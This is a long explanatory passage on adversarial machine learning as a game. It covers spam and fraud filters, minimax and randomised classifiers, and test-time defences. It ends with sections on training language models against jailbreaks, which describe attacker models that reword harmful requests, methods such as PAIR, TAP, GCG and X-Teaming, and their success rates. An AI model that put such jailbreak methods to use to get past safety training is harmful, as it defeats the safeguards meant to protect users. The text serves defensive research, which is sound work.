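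The data were 68,338 emails and about 3.2 million genuine and fake reviews of mobile phones and accessories. The new filter did better than ordinary logistic regression mainly in later years. Its results depended on the amount of simulated spam used in training: 5% or 7.5% of the amount of real spam worked best, while 25% gave the worst email results in every year but one. The strongest result is for reviews from 2012 to 2014, where the model beat the 2011 game at all seven settings, so a defender could have chosen any of them and still done better.

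A weakness of the model is that it puts no penalty on changing a message. A spammer who optimised without limit would put every innocent word into every message and leave out every suspicious one. Benfield and colleagues found that the results were highly sensitive to the solver's starting point, and were best when it started from the word frequencies of real messages. The simulated spam probably stays realistic because the solver starts there and doesn't move far, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the game itself.

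### Payment fraud

*Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018) points out that card fraud and spam both involve very unequal numbers of good and bad cases and many cheap attempts. The costs of disguise differ, though. A thief can choose the amount, shop and time of a purchase, but he can't change the cardholder's earlier purchases and may not know what they were. Many of the changes he can make reduce his profit. If a bank checks every purchase above $500, a thief who spends $450 instead of $900 to avoid the check gets half as much.

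A squared penalty describes this poorly, because it makes the first dollar of change almost free and the last one expensive, whereas each dollar costs him the same. The bank may also calculate some of the model's features from several purchases, such as the card's total spending that day, so altering one purchase can change many features at once. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that attackers face relatively few such constraints with images, and that methods designed for images are hard to adapt to more constrained data. It adds that researchers have developed most attacks against static systems, while many real applications process a continuous stream of data.

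False alarms can cost the defender more than fraud does, because honest payments are far more common. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, at $200 each, and that a model stops 90 of them along with 1% of the honest payments. The ten missed frauds cost $2,000. The 999 false alarms cost almost $5,000 if each one costs $5 in phone calls and lost sales. Halving the false alarms would save about $2,500, so it would be worth letting up to 12 more frauds through. The least-squares game can give some errors more weight than others. To make an error on one example count c times as much, the defender multiplies that example's x, y and z by √c in the formula for his loss, and the exact solvers still work.

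Delayed labels add to the cost in another way. A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder complains, perhaps weeks later. Until then its records show the payment as honest, so a model trained on recent data learns to accept the very disguises that are working. If one disguise gets 20 payments of $200 past the model each day and complaints take 30 days to arrive, the bank loses $120,000 before it sees the first label. The defender's cost is therefore

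c · (honest payments blocked) + (total value of the frauds missed)

added up over the whole time until a corrected model is in place, where c is the cost of a false alarm. The longer the delay, the more a defender gains by anticipating the fraudster's response instead of waiting to observe it.

It is less clear whether game-based training achieves this. Lunghi, in a thesis on card fraud, writes that traditional detection does not allow for fraudsters who adapt. In an early attempt to address this, *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, Zeager and colleagues modelled the fraudster's best strategy against a logistic regression classifier and adapted the classifier in advance. They found that classifiers trained against this adversary and regularly retrained did better than static ones. But retraining helps against any change in the data, so a fairer comparison would be with an ordinary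 classifier retrained just as often.

In later work, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* that such training reduces performance by less than 7% when no attack takes place. This loss may be easier to accept in fraud detection than in image recognition, since most thieves have a reason to make their purchases look honest. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, developed a way to train equilibrium classifiers without knowing the distribution of honest data. The method's error bounds do not depend on the number of possible transactions, which grows exponentially with the number of features. They tested it on a simulated fraud game built from a public set of real card data. *A Rule-Based and Game-Theoretic Approach to Online Credit Card Fraud Detection*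 proposes a two-stage system that applies ordinary rules first and then a game-theoretic component.

These studies are weak evidence about deployed systems. The players in a simulated game have the goals that the researchers gave them, and records of past fraud, like archived spam, don't show how attackers would respond to a new model. Banks also have good reason not to publish what works, so they may have results that aren't public. A direct test would put a game-trained model on a random half of a bank's cards and an ordinary model, retrained equally often, on the other half, then compare losses over several months. This test could still exaggerate the benefit, because fraudsters who found one group of cards harder to use might move to the other.

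## Who moves first, and what randomising changes

In game theory, the order of moves depends on what each player has observed when choosing, not on the date. A bank that deploys a new fraud model moves before the thieves who study the model, but after the thieves whose purchases it used to train the model. A spammer who writes his messages a week after a filter goes live, knowing nothing about it, effectively moves at the same time as the defender.

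The defender moves first if the attacker has seen the model. The attacker moves first if the defender has seen the altered inputs before choosing a model for them. If neither has seen the other's choice, they move simultaneously. Whether moving first helps depends largely on whether the game is zero-sum.

### The minimax inequality

Let L(θ, a) be the defender's loss when he chooses the model θ and the attacker chooses the attack a. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wants this number to be as high as possible. The minimax inequality compares the two orders:

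max over a of [ min over θ of L(θ, a) ] ≤ min over θ of [ max over a of L(θ, a) ]

The left side is the defender's loss when the attacker moves first, and the right side is the defender's loss when the defender moves first. For any attack a and model θ, the defender's best reply to a has a loss of at most L(θ, a), and the worst attack on θ causes a loss of at least L(θ, a). This holds for every pair, including the attacker's opening attack and the defender's opening model, so the left side is at most the right side.

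Moving first therefore never helps in a zero-sum game. The first player has to prepare for every response, while the second responds to one known choice. The order makes no difference whenever the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The spam filter with one parameter was such a game, and the best threshold gave one error whether the defender or the spammer moved first.

### Two classifiers and a coin

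*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the order does matter. The inputs lie on a line, with half in the negative class at 0 and half in the positive class, split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that outputs "positive" to the left of −1/2 and one that outputs "positive" to the right of 1/2.

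The adversarial risk of a classifier is 1 minus its robust accuracy. The attacker can always defeat the positive points by moving them to 0, where both classifiers output "negative". His only real choice is which way to move the negative points:

| Risk | Negative points moved to −1 | Negative points moved to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand classifier | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right-hand classifier | 1/2 | 1 |

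A defender who chooses either classifier before the attack has a risk of 1. Seeing the attack first lowers the risk to 1/2, because the defender can then pick the classifier that the attack doesn't fool.

Suppose the defender tosses a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. Whichever way the attacker moves a negative point, he fools only one classifier, so the attack works half the time. The positive points contribute 1/2 to the risk and the negative points contribute 1/4, for a total of 3/4. The attacker can also toss a coin to choose the direction. Each classifier then has a risk of 3/4, so the defender gains nothing by knowing the attacker's probabilities. The two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

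The example works only because the defender is limited to these two classifiers. A constant classifier that outputs "negative" for every input misclassifies exactly the positive half whatever the attacker does, so its risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move all the positive points to 0, where the negative points are. If the defender may use the constant classifier, the order of moves makes no difference and neither player needs to randomise.

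### When the gap between the orders closes

Meunier and colleagues proved that the gap always vanishes when both players may randomise:

min over μ of [ max over Q of E[L] ] = max over Q of [ min over μ of E[L] ]

Here μ is a mixture, meaning a probability distribution over classifiers. Q is the distribution of inputs after the attacker moves each one to a random point within distance ε, and E[L] is the average loss over both random choices.

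The theorem assumes that the loss lies between zero and some fixed limit, and that an arbitrarily small change to an input may make the loss drop suddenly but not jump up. The error count meets these conditions for neural networks with continuous activation functions, provided that a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. Cross-entropy meets them only if it is capped. Under these assumptions, the attacker always has an optimal random attack. The defender may have no optimal mixture of classifiers, only mixtures that come arbitrarily close to optimal, but an optimal mixture does exist when the set of classifiers is finite.

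Only the player who moves first needs to randomise. An attacker who knows the defender's mixture of classifiers can do as well with one fixed change to each input as with any random attack, and a defender who knows the attacker's random strategy likewise gains nothing from mixing classifiers. A defender who uses the best mixture can publish its probabilities without increasing the risk, because the attacker could have done just as much damage without seeing them. The risk may still be high, as it is when the attacker can make inputs from different classes identical.

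The theorem doesn't provide the mixture, and even finding the worst attack on a given one is usually NP-hard. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 by alternating between attacking the current mixture, updating the networks and updating the probabilities. Their mixtures were more than one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network and no less accurate on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The researchers kept the better of two runs for each setting and said that the amount of computation required made precise conclusions difficult.

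Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* that this training method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Their alternative adds random noise to the attack steps and adjusts the networks and their probabilities together. They prove that an idealised version, which changes continuously instead of in steps, converges to a mixed equilibrium.

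*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) uses similar reasoning to train a guardrail, a classifier that detects harmful inputs to a language model. A second model generates inputs that the guardrail is likely to misjudge. The paper proves that the players' updates converge to a Nash equilibrium, because the objective is convex in one player's probabilities and concave in the other's. But the objective is generally neither convex nor concave in a neural network's parameters, which are what training changes, so the proof describes an idealised version of the training.

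### Known probabilities, hidden draw

A mixture protects the defender even if the attacker knows the probabilities, but not if he knows which classifier will be drawn. A spammer who can tell which filter will check his next message faces a single filter again, and in the two-classifier example the risk returns to 1. This could happen if the program chose the filter by a predictable rule, such as the time of day.

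Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. Suppose the provider tosses a new coin for each message, and a spammer's message has an even chance of getting through. If he sends it five times, the probability that at least one copy arrives is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. The provider could use the same toss for all similar messages, but the spammer could then find out by trial which filter he faced.

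### Whether the defender needs chance at all

In the example, the constant classifier made the coin unnecessary, but researchers have disagreed about whether some deterministic classifier can always make randomising unnecessary. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that randomness gives the defender a real advantage. They studied a game with two classes in which the attacker gains 1 for each error and loses c, a penalty between 0 and 1, for each altered input. The defender's loss is the error rate minus c times the fraction of inputs altered.

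They proved that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium. The attacker alters only inputs that are close enough to the boundary to cross it. This moves the positive inputs out of the strip on the positive side of the boundary, so the defender's best reply is to label that strip negative. That moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Without the penalty for altering inputs, an equilibrium can exist, because the attacker loses nothing by pushing every input towards the boundary, including those that can't cross it.

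Pinot and colleagues conclude that a deterministic defender always does worse by moving first than by moving second. That conclusion also requires each player to have an optimal strategy when moving first, because the two sides of the minimax inequality can be equal even if no pair of strategies attains that value.

For any deterministic classifier, their second theorem describes a mixture that beats it. The defender finds the optimal attack on that classifier, then builds a second classifier that is the best reply to the attack. The defender uses the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is larger than both c and 1 − c. The improvement depends on the penalty c for altering an input. An attack that fools only the second classifier succeeds with probability 1 − p, which is less than c, so the attacker would lose by making it. With c = 0.3 and p = 0.8, such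 an attack gains 0.2 on average and incurs a penalty of 0.3. Attacks on the first classifier may still be worthwhile, but the second now stops some of them. The improvement is at most 1 − p, so it shrinks to zero as c does.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, set out to resolve conflicting findings about randomised classifiers. They showed that for any randomised binary classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well.

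To see why, let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier outputs "positive" for the input x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that outputs "positive" exactly when h(x) is above t. Suppose that the attacker can raise h as high as 0.7 for some negative input. The randomised classifier then gets this input wrong 70% of the time, and 70% of the deterministic classifiers get it wrong, namely those with t below 0.7. The same holds for positive inputs. The risk of the randomised classifier is therefore the average risk of the deterministic ones over all values of t, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the randomised classifier.

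In the two-classifier example, the coin toss makes h equal to 1/2 at the points −1 and 1, and 0 at the point 0. Every t below 1/2 gives a classifier with a risk of 1, and every t from 1/2 upwards gives the constant classifier, which has a risk of 1/2. The average risk over t is 3/4, which equals the risk of the coin toss.

This argument fails when the attacker incurs a penalty for altering the input, because only a randomised classifier can make an attack succeed too rarely to justify the penalty. The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. The 2023 result is more relevant to a spammer for whom rewriting a message carries almost no penalty.

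Even then, the better deterministic classifier may be outside the set the defender knows how to train, as the constant classifier was outside the original pair. It may also take more computation. The threshold version of a mixture of ten networks has to run all ten on each input to calculate h(x), while the mixture runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give low computing requirements as a reason for the interest in such mixtures. They also proved that a mixture is never less robust than its worst member, whereas a deterministic classifier that averages its members' outputs can be less robust than every one of them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add random noise to the input, while keeping their performance.

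The threshold argument also requires exactly two classes. Suppose three inputs, each from a different class, lie at the corners of a triangle, and the attacker can move any two of them to a common point but not all three. A deterministic classifier can favour only one class at each of the three common points. An input is safe only if the classifier favours its class at both of the points it can reach. At most one input can be safe, so the risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two classes at each common point gets every input right half the time, so its risk is 1/2.

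Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, including Pinot, use graph theory to study such cases in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025). They acknowledge that the earlier theory, which is mostly about two classes, offers only limited insight into problems with more.

The early experimental evidence for mixtures was probably too optimistic. Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network, used 80% of the time, with a second network trained on attacks against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture correctly classified 55% of images under a 100-step PGD attack that used the exact probabilities, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, the mixture scored 80% and the single network 83%.

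But an attacker could have done better by ignoring the second network. If the first network was as robust as the single one, attacking it alone would reduce its accuracy to 42%. Even if the second network made no errors, the mixture would score 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 100 = 53.6%, which is below the reported 55%.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a general explanation for such results. It calls an attack consistent if it finds a harmful change whenever one exists for an input that every member of the mixture classifies correctly. An inconsistent attack makes the mixture look more robust than it is. Attacks that follow the gradient of the members' average score can be inconsistent. In the two-classifier example, the scores are −x − 1/2 and x − 1/2, so their average is −1/2 everywhere and its gradient is zero. The attack therefore has no direction in which to move a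 negative point, although moving it by 1 either way fools one of the classifiers. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag reported that existing ways of building mixtures had proved more vulnerable than their inventors first claimed.

### When it pays to go first

In a general-sum game, the leader can gain from going first, as von Stackelberg's larger producer does, because the follower is trying to raise his own payoff, not lower the leader's. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used a two-by-two game to show how much a leader can gain by committing. The version below applies their numbers to a filter and a spammer. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the spammer's, and higher is better for both.

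| | Aggressive spam | Mild spam |
|---|---|---|
| Lax filter | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Strict filter | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the defender chooses the lax filter, which gives him 1 more than the strict one whatever the spammer does. The spammer's best response is aggressive spam, and the defender gets 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

If the defender can commit to the strict filter and let the spammer see it, the spammer switches to mild spam, and the defender gets 3. The defender does better still by committing to a mixture. If he uses the strict filter with probability p, aggressive spam earns the spammer 1 − p on average and mild spam earns him p. At p = 1/2 the spammer is indifferent, and if he then chooses mild spam, the defender gets the average of 4 and 3, which is 3.5. If the defender instead sets p at 0.51, the spammer prefers mild spam, and the defender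 gets 3.49 without relying on a tie.

The defender's commitment has to be binding, because once the spammer has chosen mild spam, the defender would rather use the lax filter every time and get a payoff of 4. A spammer who expects this will go back to aggressive spam. The spammer also has to know how often the defender uses the strict filter, so in this game the defender gains by revealing the probabilities.

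A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy can always do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can commit to its own strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response. A leader who must commit to a pure strategy may do worse, as the two-classifier example shows.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds a similar benefit from randomising when people alter their own data to get a favourable decision. It identifies conditions under which the best randomised classifier is less vulnerable to such gaming than the best deterministic one, and finds that the two need comparable amounts of training data. It notes that existing regulations may limit the use of randomised decisions in some areas.

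### A spam game with simultaneous moves

Email providers and card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences, so Brückner and colleagues consider it usually pessimistic to assume that the attacker has seen the model. In their 2012 spam game, the filter and the sender choose at the same time, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

They argue that playing an equilibrium strategy is rational only if the players move simultaneously, both know all the costs and options, both minimise their own costs, and exactly one equilibrium exists. The last condition matters because players who aim for different equilibria can both do very badly.

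The least-squares game with one feature illustrates this. The data provider's honest input is 3, he wants a prediction of 0, and each squared unit of change adds 4 to his loss. If the true value is 2.4, the game has two equilibria. In one, the defender uses a weight of 1 and the provider changes the input to 2.4. In the other, the weight is 4 and the input is 0.6. The prediction is correct in both. But if the defender uses a weight of 4 while the provider has prepared for a weight of 1, the prediction is 4 × 2.4 = 9.6, which is 7.2 too high, and the provider's loss rises from 7.2 to 93.6.

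Brückner and colleagues proved that at least one equilibrium exists if both losses are smooth and convex, both players' penalties are strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount), and both choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. For the equilibrium to be unique, they also require the two losses to have the same curvature and the penalties to be large enough. In the logistic version with equally weighted messages, it is sufficient that

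λρ ≥ 1

where λ is the defender's penalty on large weights and ρ the sender's penalty on changes, as in the 2011 game. At ρ = 8, which they used in their main spam tests, λ must be at least 0.125. The more freely the sender can rewrite his mail, the more strongly the defender has to keep his weights small.

These conditions replaced an earlier theorem in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009). Kanzow found that its proof wrongly assumed that if all eigenvalues of two matrices have positive real parts, so do the eigenvalues of their sum. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 12 and −8.

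The new condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran two solvers from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. When λρ was at least 1, every run reached the same filter. This was still true when λρ was as low as 1/4. When it was 1/8 or 1/16, some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria.

If the sender has seen the filter, he has no reason to change his plan when the equilibrium is unique and the costs were estimated correctly, because his equilibrium mail is already the best response to the equilibrium filter. But the defender has probably missed a better filter, because he chose his weights as if the mail were fixed, whereas a leader would have allowed for the sender's reaction to each choice.

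The mistake can be much worse when no equilibrium exists. In the one-feature game with a true value of 6, a leader chooses a weight of 2, the provider alters the input to 1.5, and the prediction is 3. A defender who treated that input as fixed would raise the weight to 4, because 4 × 1.5 = 6. After seeing the new weight, the provider would lower the input to 0.6, and the prediction would fall to 2.4. Repeating the reasoning gives a weight of 10 and a prediction of about 1.2. The existence theorem rules this out by requiring a limit on the defender's weights and a penalty on large ones, and the least-squares game has neither.

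### Models in which the attacker leads

Some papers make the attacker the leader instead. Hossain, Tavakkoli and Sengupta (2022) do so in *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack* because the attacker starts by manipulating data and the classifier responds by retraining. They trained a network to read CAPTCHAs, altered the images with either FGSM or a single-pixel change, and retrained the network with the altered images included. FGSM cut the original network's accuracy to 33%. The paper also calls the game simultaneous, which contradicts the idea that the classifier responds to the attack.

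This order doesn't fit FGSM, which calculates its changes from the gradient of an existing network, so the defender has already moved when the attack begins. After retraining, the network's accuracy on the altered images measures how well it resists an attack designed for the earlier network, but a new attacker could target the retrained one. Pinot and colleagues make the same point about adversarial training in their own game, where a different attack becomes the best one once a classifier has adapted to the first.

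By the minimax inequality, the defender's loss in a zero-sum game is never higher when the attacker leads than when the defender leads. An analysis that wrongly assumes the attacker leads can therefore understate the defender's loss but never overstate it. In the two-classifier example, it would give a risk of 1/2 when the real risk is 1.

An attacker leads if he can't change his inputs after the defender has responded to them. A poisoning attacker is in this position. So is a spammer who has just sent a million copies of a message, if the provider can update its filter before most people open their mail. Dalvi and colleagues' second filter was such a response, designed for mail that spammers had altered to beat the first. The defender becomes the leader again as soon as the spammer can try a new message on the updated filter.

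## Repeated rounds, in which both sides keep adapting

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of moves in a long contest depends on how fast each side adapts. In the paper's example, a provider retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers rewrite their mail once a week. For most of the week, the filter is a response to that week's mail. A spammer who understands this writes mail that will still get through after the filter has adapted, so the spammers lead and the provider follows. If the filter stayed the same for months, the spammers could fit their mail to it, and the provider would lead.

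### Speed and leadership

The opponents in their model are people who alter their own data to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. An applicant wants a loan and gains nothing from the bank's other errors, so the game is general-sum.

The defender chooses a model's parameters θ, and the applicants choose a change μ to their features. Each side has its own loss, which depends on both choices. Neither knows the other's loss function, so both have to learn from experience. In each epoch, the slower side updates its choice once, and then the faster side updates its own τ times. The applicants update at a fixed pace, and the defender, who knows that pace, decides whether to be slower or faster.

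If τ is large, the faster side has time to reach its best response within each epoch, so the slower side's results depend only on its own choice and the best response to it, as a leader's do. Zrnic and colleagues prove that the contest converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. The proof assumes that each side always has exactly one best response, and that the applicants learn to do as well on average as they would with the best fixed choice. If the defender leads, the proof also assumes that his loss after the applicants' response is a convex function of θ. Without convexity, Zrnic and colleagues show only that he reaches a local optimum.

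By the minimax inequality, neither side can gain by leading in a zero-sum game. Here, both sides can be better off when the applicants lead. The paper's linear regression example shows why, and one feature is enough to follow it. Suppose that a feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the value the defender wants to predict is x itself. He predicts wx. Every applicant wants a high prediction and can add the same amount s to x, up to 2. The defender's average squared error is then

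(1 − w)² + w²s²

and the applicants raise their predictions by ws. If the defender leads, the applicants add the full 2 for any positive w, and his best weight is 0.2. If the applicants lead, his best response to s is w = 1/(1 + s²). The applicants then gain s/(1 + s²), which is highest at s = 1.

| Leader | Amount added | Weight | Defender's error | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
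| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Applicants who lead hold back because a larger change would make the defender give the feature less weight. A saboteur who wanted the largest possible error would add 2 and cause an error of 0.8 whether leading or following. The example also depends on the model having no constant term. Every applicant adds the same amount, so a defender who could subtract a constant would have no error, whoever led.

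Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression when only the applicants who deserve a refusal alter their data. Neither side does worse when the applicants lead, and sometimes both do better. They checked this in a simulation with 100 data points and 50,000 epochs, in which the faster side made 200 updates per epoch. When applicants could change the feature by up to 2, and 10% or 50% of them deserved approval, both sides did better with the applicants leading. When the limit was 1, or 90% deserved approval, the order made no difference in the long run. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that real people behave this way.

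The players may also compete over who leads and who follows. Zrnic and colleagues note that if both sides prefer to lead, each has a reason to wait for the other, and they may never interact. In a zero-sum game against a saboteur, both sides instead have a reason to be fast.

A defender who retrains often can still adapt slowly, because he also has to find out which inputs were attacks. A bank that learns of fraud from complaints 30 days later can retrain every night and still adapt more slowly than thieves who change how they disguise the fraud every week. The theorem also requires a large difference in speed. When the two sides adapt at similar speeds, it doesn't determine which side leads, and players who take turns can end up in a cycle, as Balcan and colleagues showed for linear classifiers.

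### Defences that adapt to each input

The fastest defender would respond to every input separately. Test-time defences try to do this by running extra computation on each input. Some alter the input to undo a possible attack before the model classifies it, while others adjust the model's parameters or internal signals for that one input. Both happen after the attacker has sent the input, so the defender seems to move last.

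He doesn't have it if the attacker knows the rule. Let p(x) be the change that the rule makes to an input x. The attacker then looks for the δ that solves

max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ + p(x + δ), y)

The defender has committed to the rule, so the attacker can calculate its effect on any input before sending it. Suppose the one-parameter spam filter has a threshold of 4.5, and the provider suspects that messages scoring between 2.5 and 4.5 are disguised spam. The program adds 2 to their scores before applying the threshold. This catches a spam message whose sender has lowered its score from 6 to 3. But the program now blocks everything above 2.5, just as a fixed filter with a threshold of 2.5 would, so it also blocks the legitimate message at 3. To get a real last move, the provider would have to choose the rule after seeing the attack, or use something the spammer can't predict, such as a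 random draw.

A test-time defence may still be a good commitment, because a model combined with the defence's rule could be more robust than the model alone. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine such defences for image classifiers. Their attacker knew each defence's rule and all the parameters, but not the outcome of any random draws. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, and classification time as a multiple of the time without the defence.

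| What the defence does | Claimed | Re-tested | Same model without it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects the network's internal signals | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Alters the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
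| Makes the outputs for two versions of the image agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Alters the image until an attack detector finds it harmless | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores structure that natural images share | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The perturbation limit ε was 8, except for the defence that corrects internal signals, where it was 2. For that defence, the "claimed" figure comes from Croce and colleagues' repeat of the original test. The original result was about 50%.

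Four of the nine defences made a robust model slightly worse, and one had no effect. Some of the losses are only 1 or 2 points, and most tests used just 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that these defences added nothing than that they did harm. The other four improved models that initially had little or no robustness. The generative model's 34-point gain is large, but its result is still far below those of the robust models in the same table, which need no extra time.

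Many of the original tests attacked the underlying model and then passed the altered images to the full defence. This let the defender move last, which he could not do in practice. In at least two cases, the attack software also returned the original image whenever it failed to fool the underlying model, so most of the supposedly attacked images were unaltered.

The defence that raises confidence in the model's first answer doesn't change that answer, so it could never have worked. It only disrupts attacks that rely on confidence scores, and an attack that used only the final class did equally well with and without it. Croce and colleagues still consider test-time adaptation promising. RobustBench does not accept models that optimise while classifying, so its records come from fixed models.

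### Training language models against attackers

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, an attacker rewords such a request until the model complies. Adversarial training should help against jailbreaks too, but the attacker's part of the problem is much harder with text than with images.

A word can't change by a tiny amount, as a colour value can, and a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of replacing it with a completely different word. The permitted changes are also hard to define, because they include every prompt that still asks for the same thing, and deciding which prompts do so takes judgement. Deciding whether an attack succeeded takes judgement too, because a reply has no single correct class. Some earlier methods searched for each attack separately, which could take hours. Researchers therefore often train a second language model to write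 the attacks.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use one model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. They call the method Self-RedTeam. A round starts with a prompt, which is harmful half the time. The attacker rewrites a harmful prompt to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. A separate classifier, the judge, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

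The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. Without the harmless prompts, it could earn both rewards by refusing everything. The attacker receives the negative of each of the defender's rewards, plus a reward for preserving the original prompt's harmful or harmless intent. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward outputs more likely.

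Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the judge would rate the defender's reply to every possible prompt as safe. The defender can always refuse, which the proof counts as a reward of 0, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt gave the defender less than 0, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium. The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. It also applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice, and the extra rewards mean the actual game is not exactly zero-sum.

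To see what an evolving attacker adds, they also trained a defender on a fixed collection of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model. The first four columns give the percentage of harmful prompts from four public collections that succeeded. The fifth gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, and the sixth gives how often a judge preferred its replies to those of GPT-4o on ordinary tasks.

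| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play was safer on three of the four collections and about equal on DAN. Training for both models also included ordinary conversations. Without them, the score in the last column fell to about 21% for self-play and 23% for fixed attacks, a large loss of usefulness that the safety scores don't measure.

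Training against a fixed opponent also hurt the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%. Once an attacker finds a tactic that works reliably, training doesn't push it to find another until the defender learns to resist the first.

The prompts in the table were written in advance. The researchers also tested the self-play model against three attack methods that were not used in training and that adjust their prompts to the model's replies. Self-play training lowered success rates against the 14B model from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, from 17.0% to 10.5% for AutoDAN, and from 76% to 66% for X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages. Training may have helped less against X-Teaming because the self-play game has only one message per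 attack. At these rates, the model is far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

### Separate models and different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that one model cannot safely play both roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Its method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time. Separate parameters stop the updates from interfering with each other directly, but *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) shows that the attacker still affects the defender through the prompts it writes.

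AdvGame also drops the zero-sum rewards. If the attacker's reward were the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The judge compares two replies and picks the better one, because language models compare replies more reliably than they score them.

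They tested the defenders against three attack methods not used in training. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG uses the model's gradients and can produce unreadable text. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| | AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
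| Llama 3.1-8B | Original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| | AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 |

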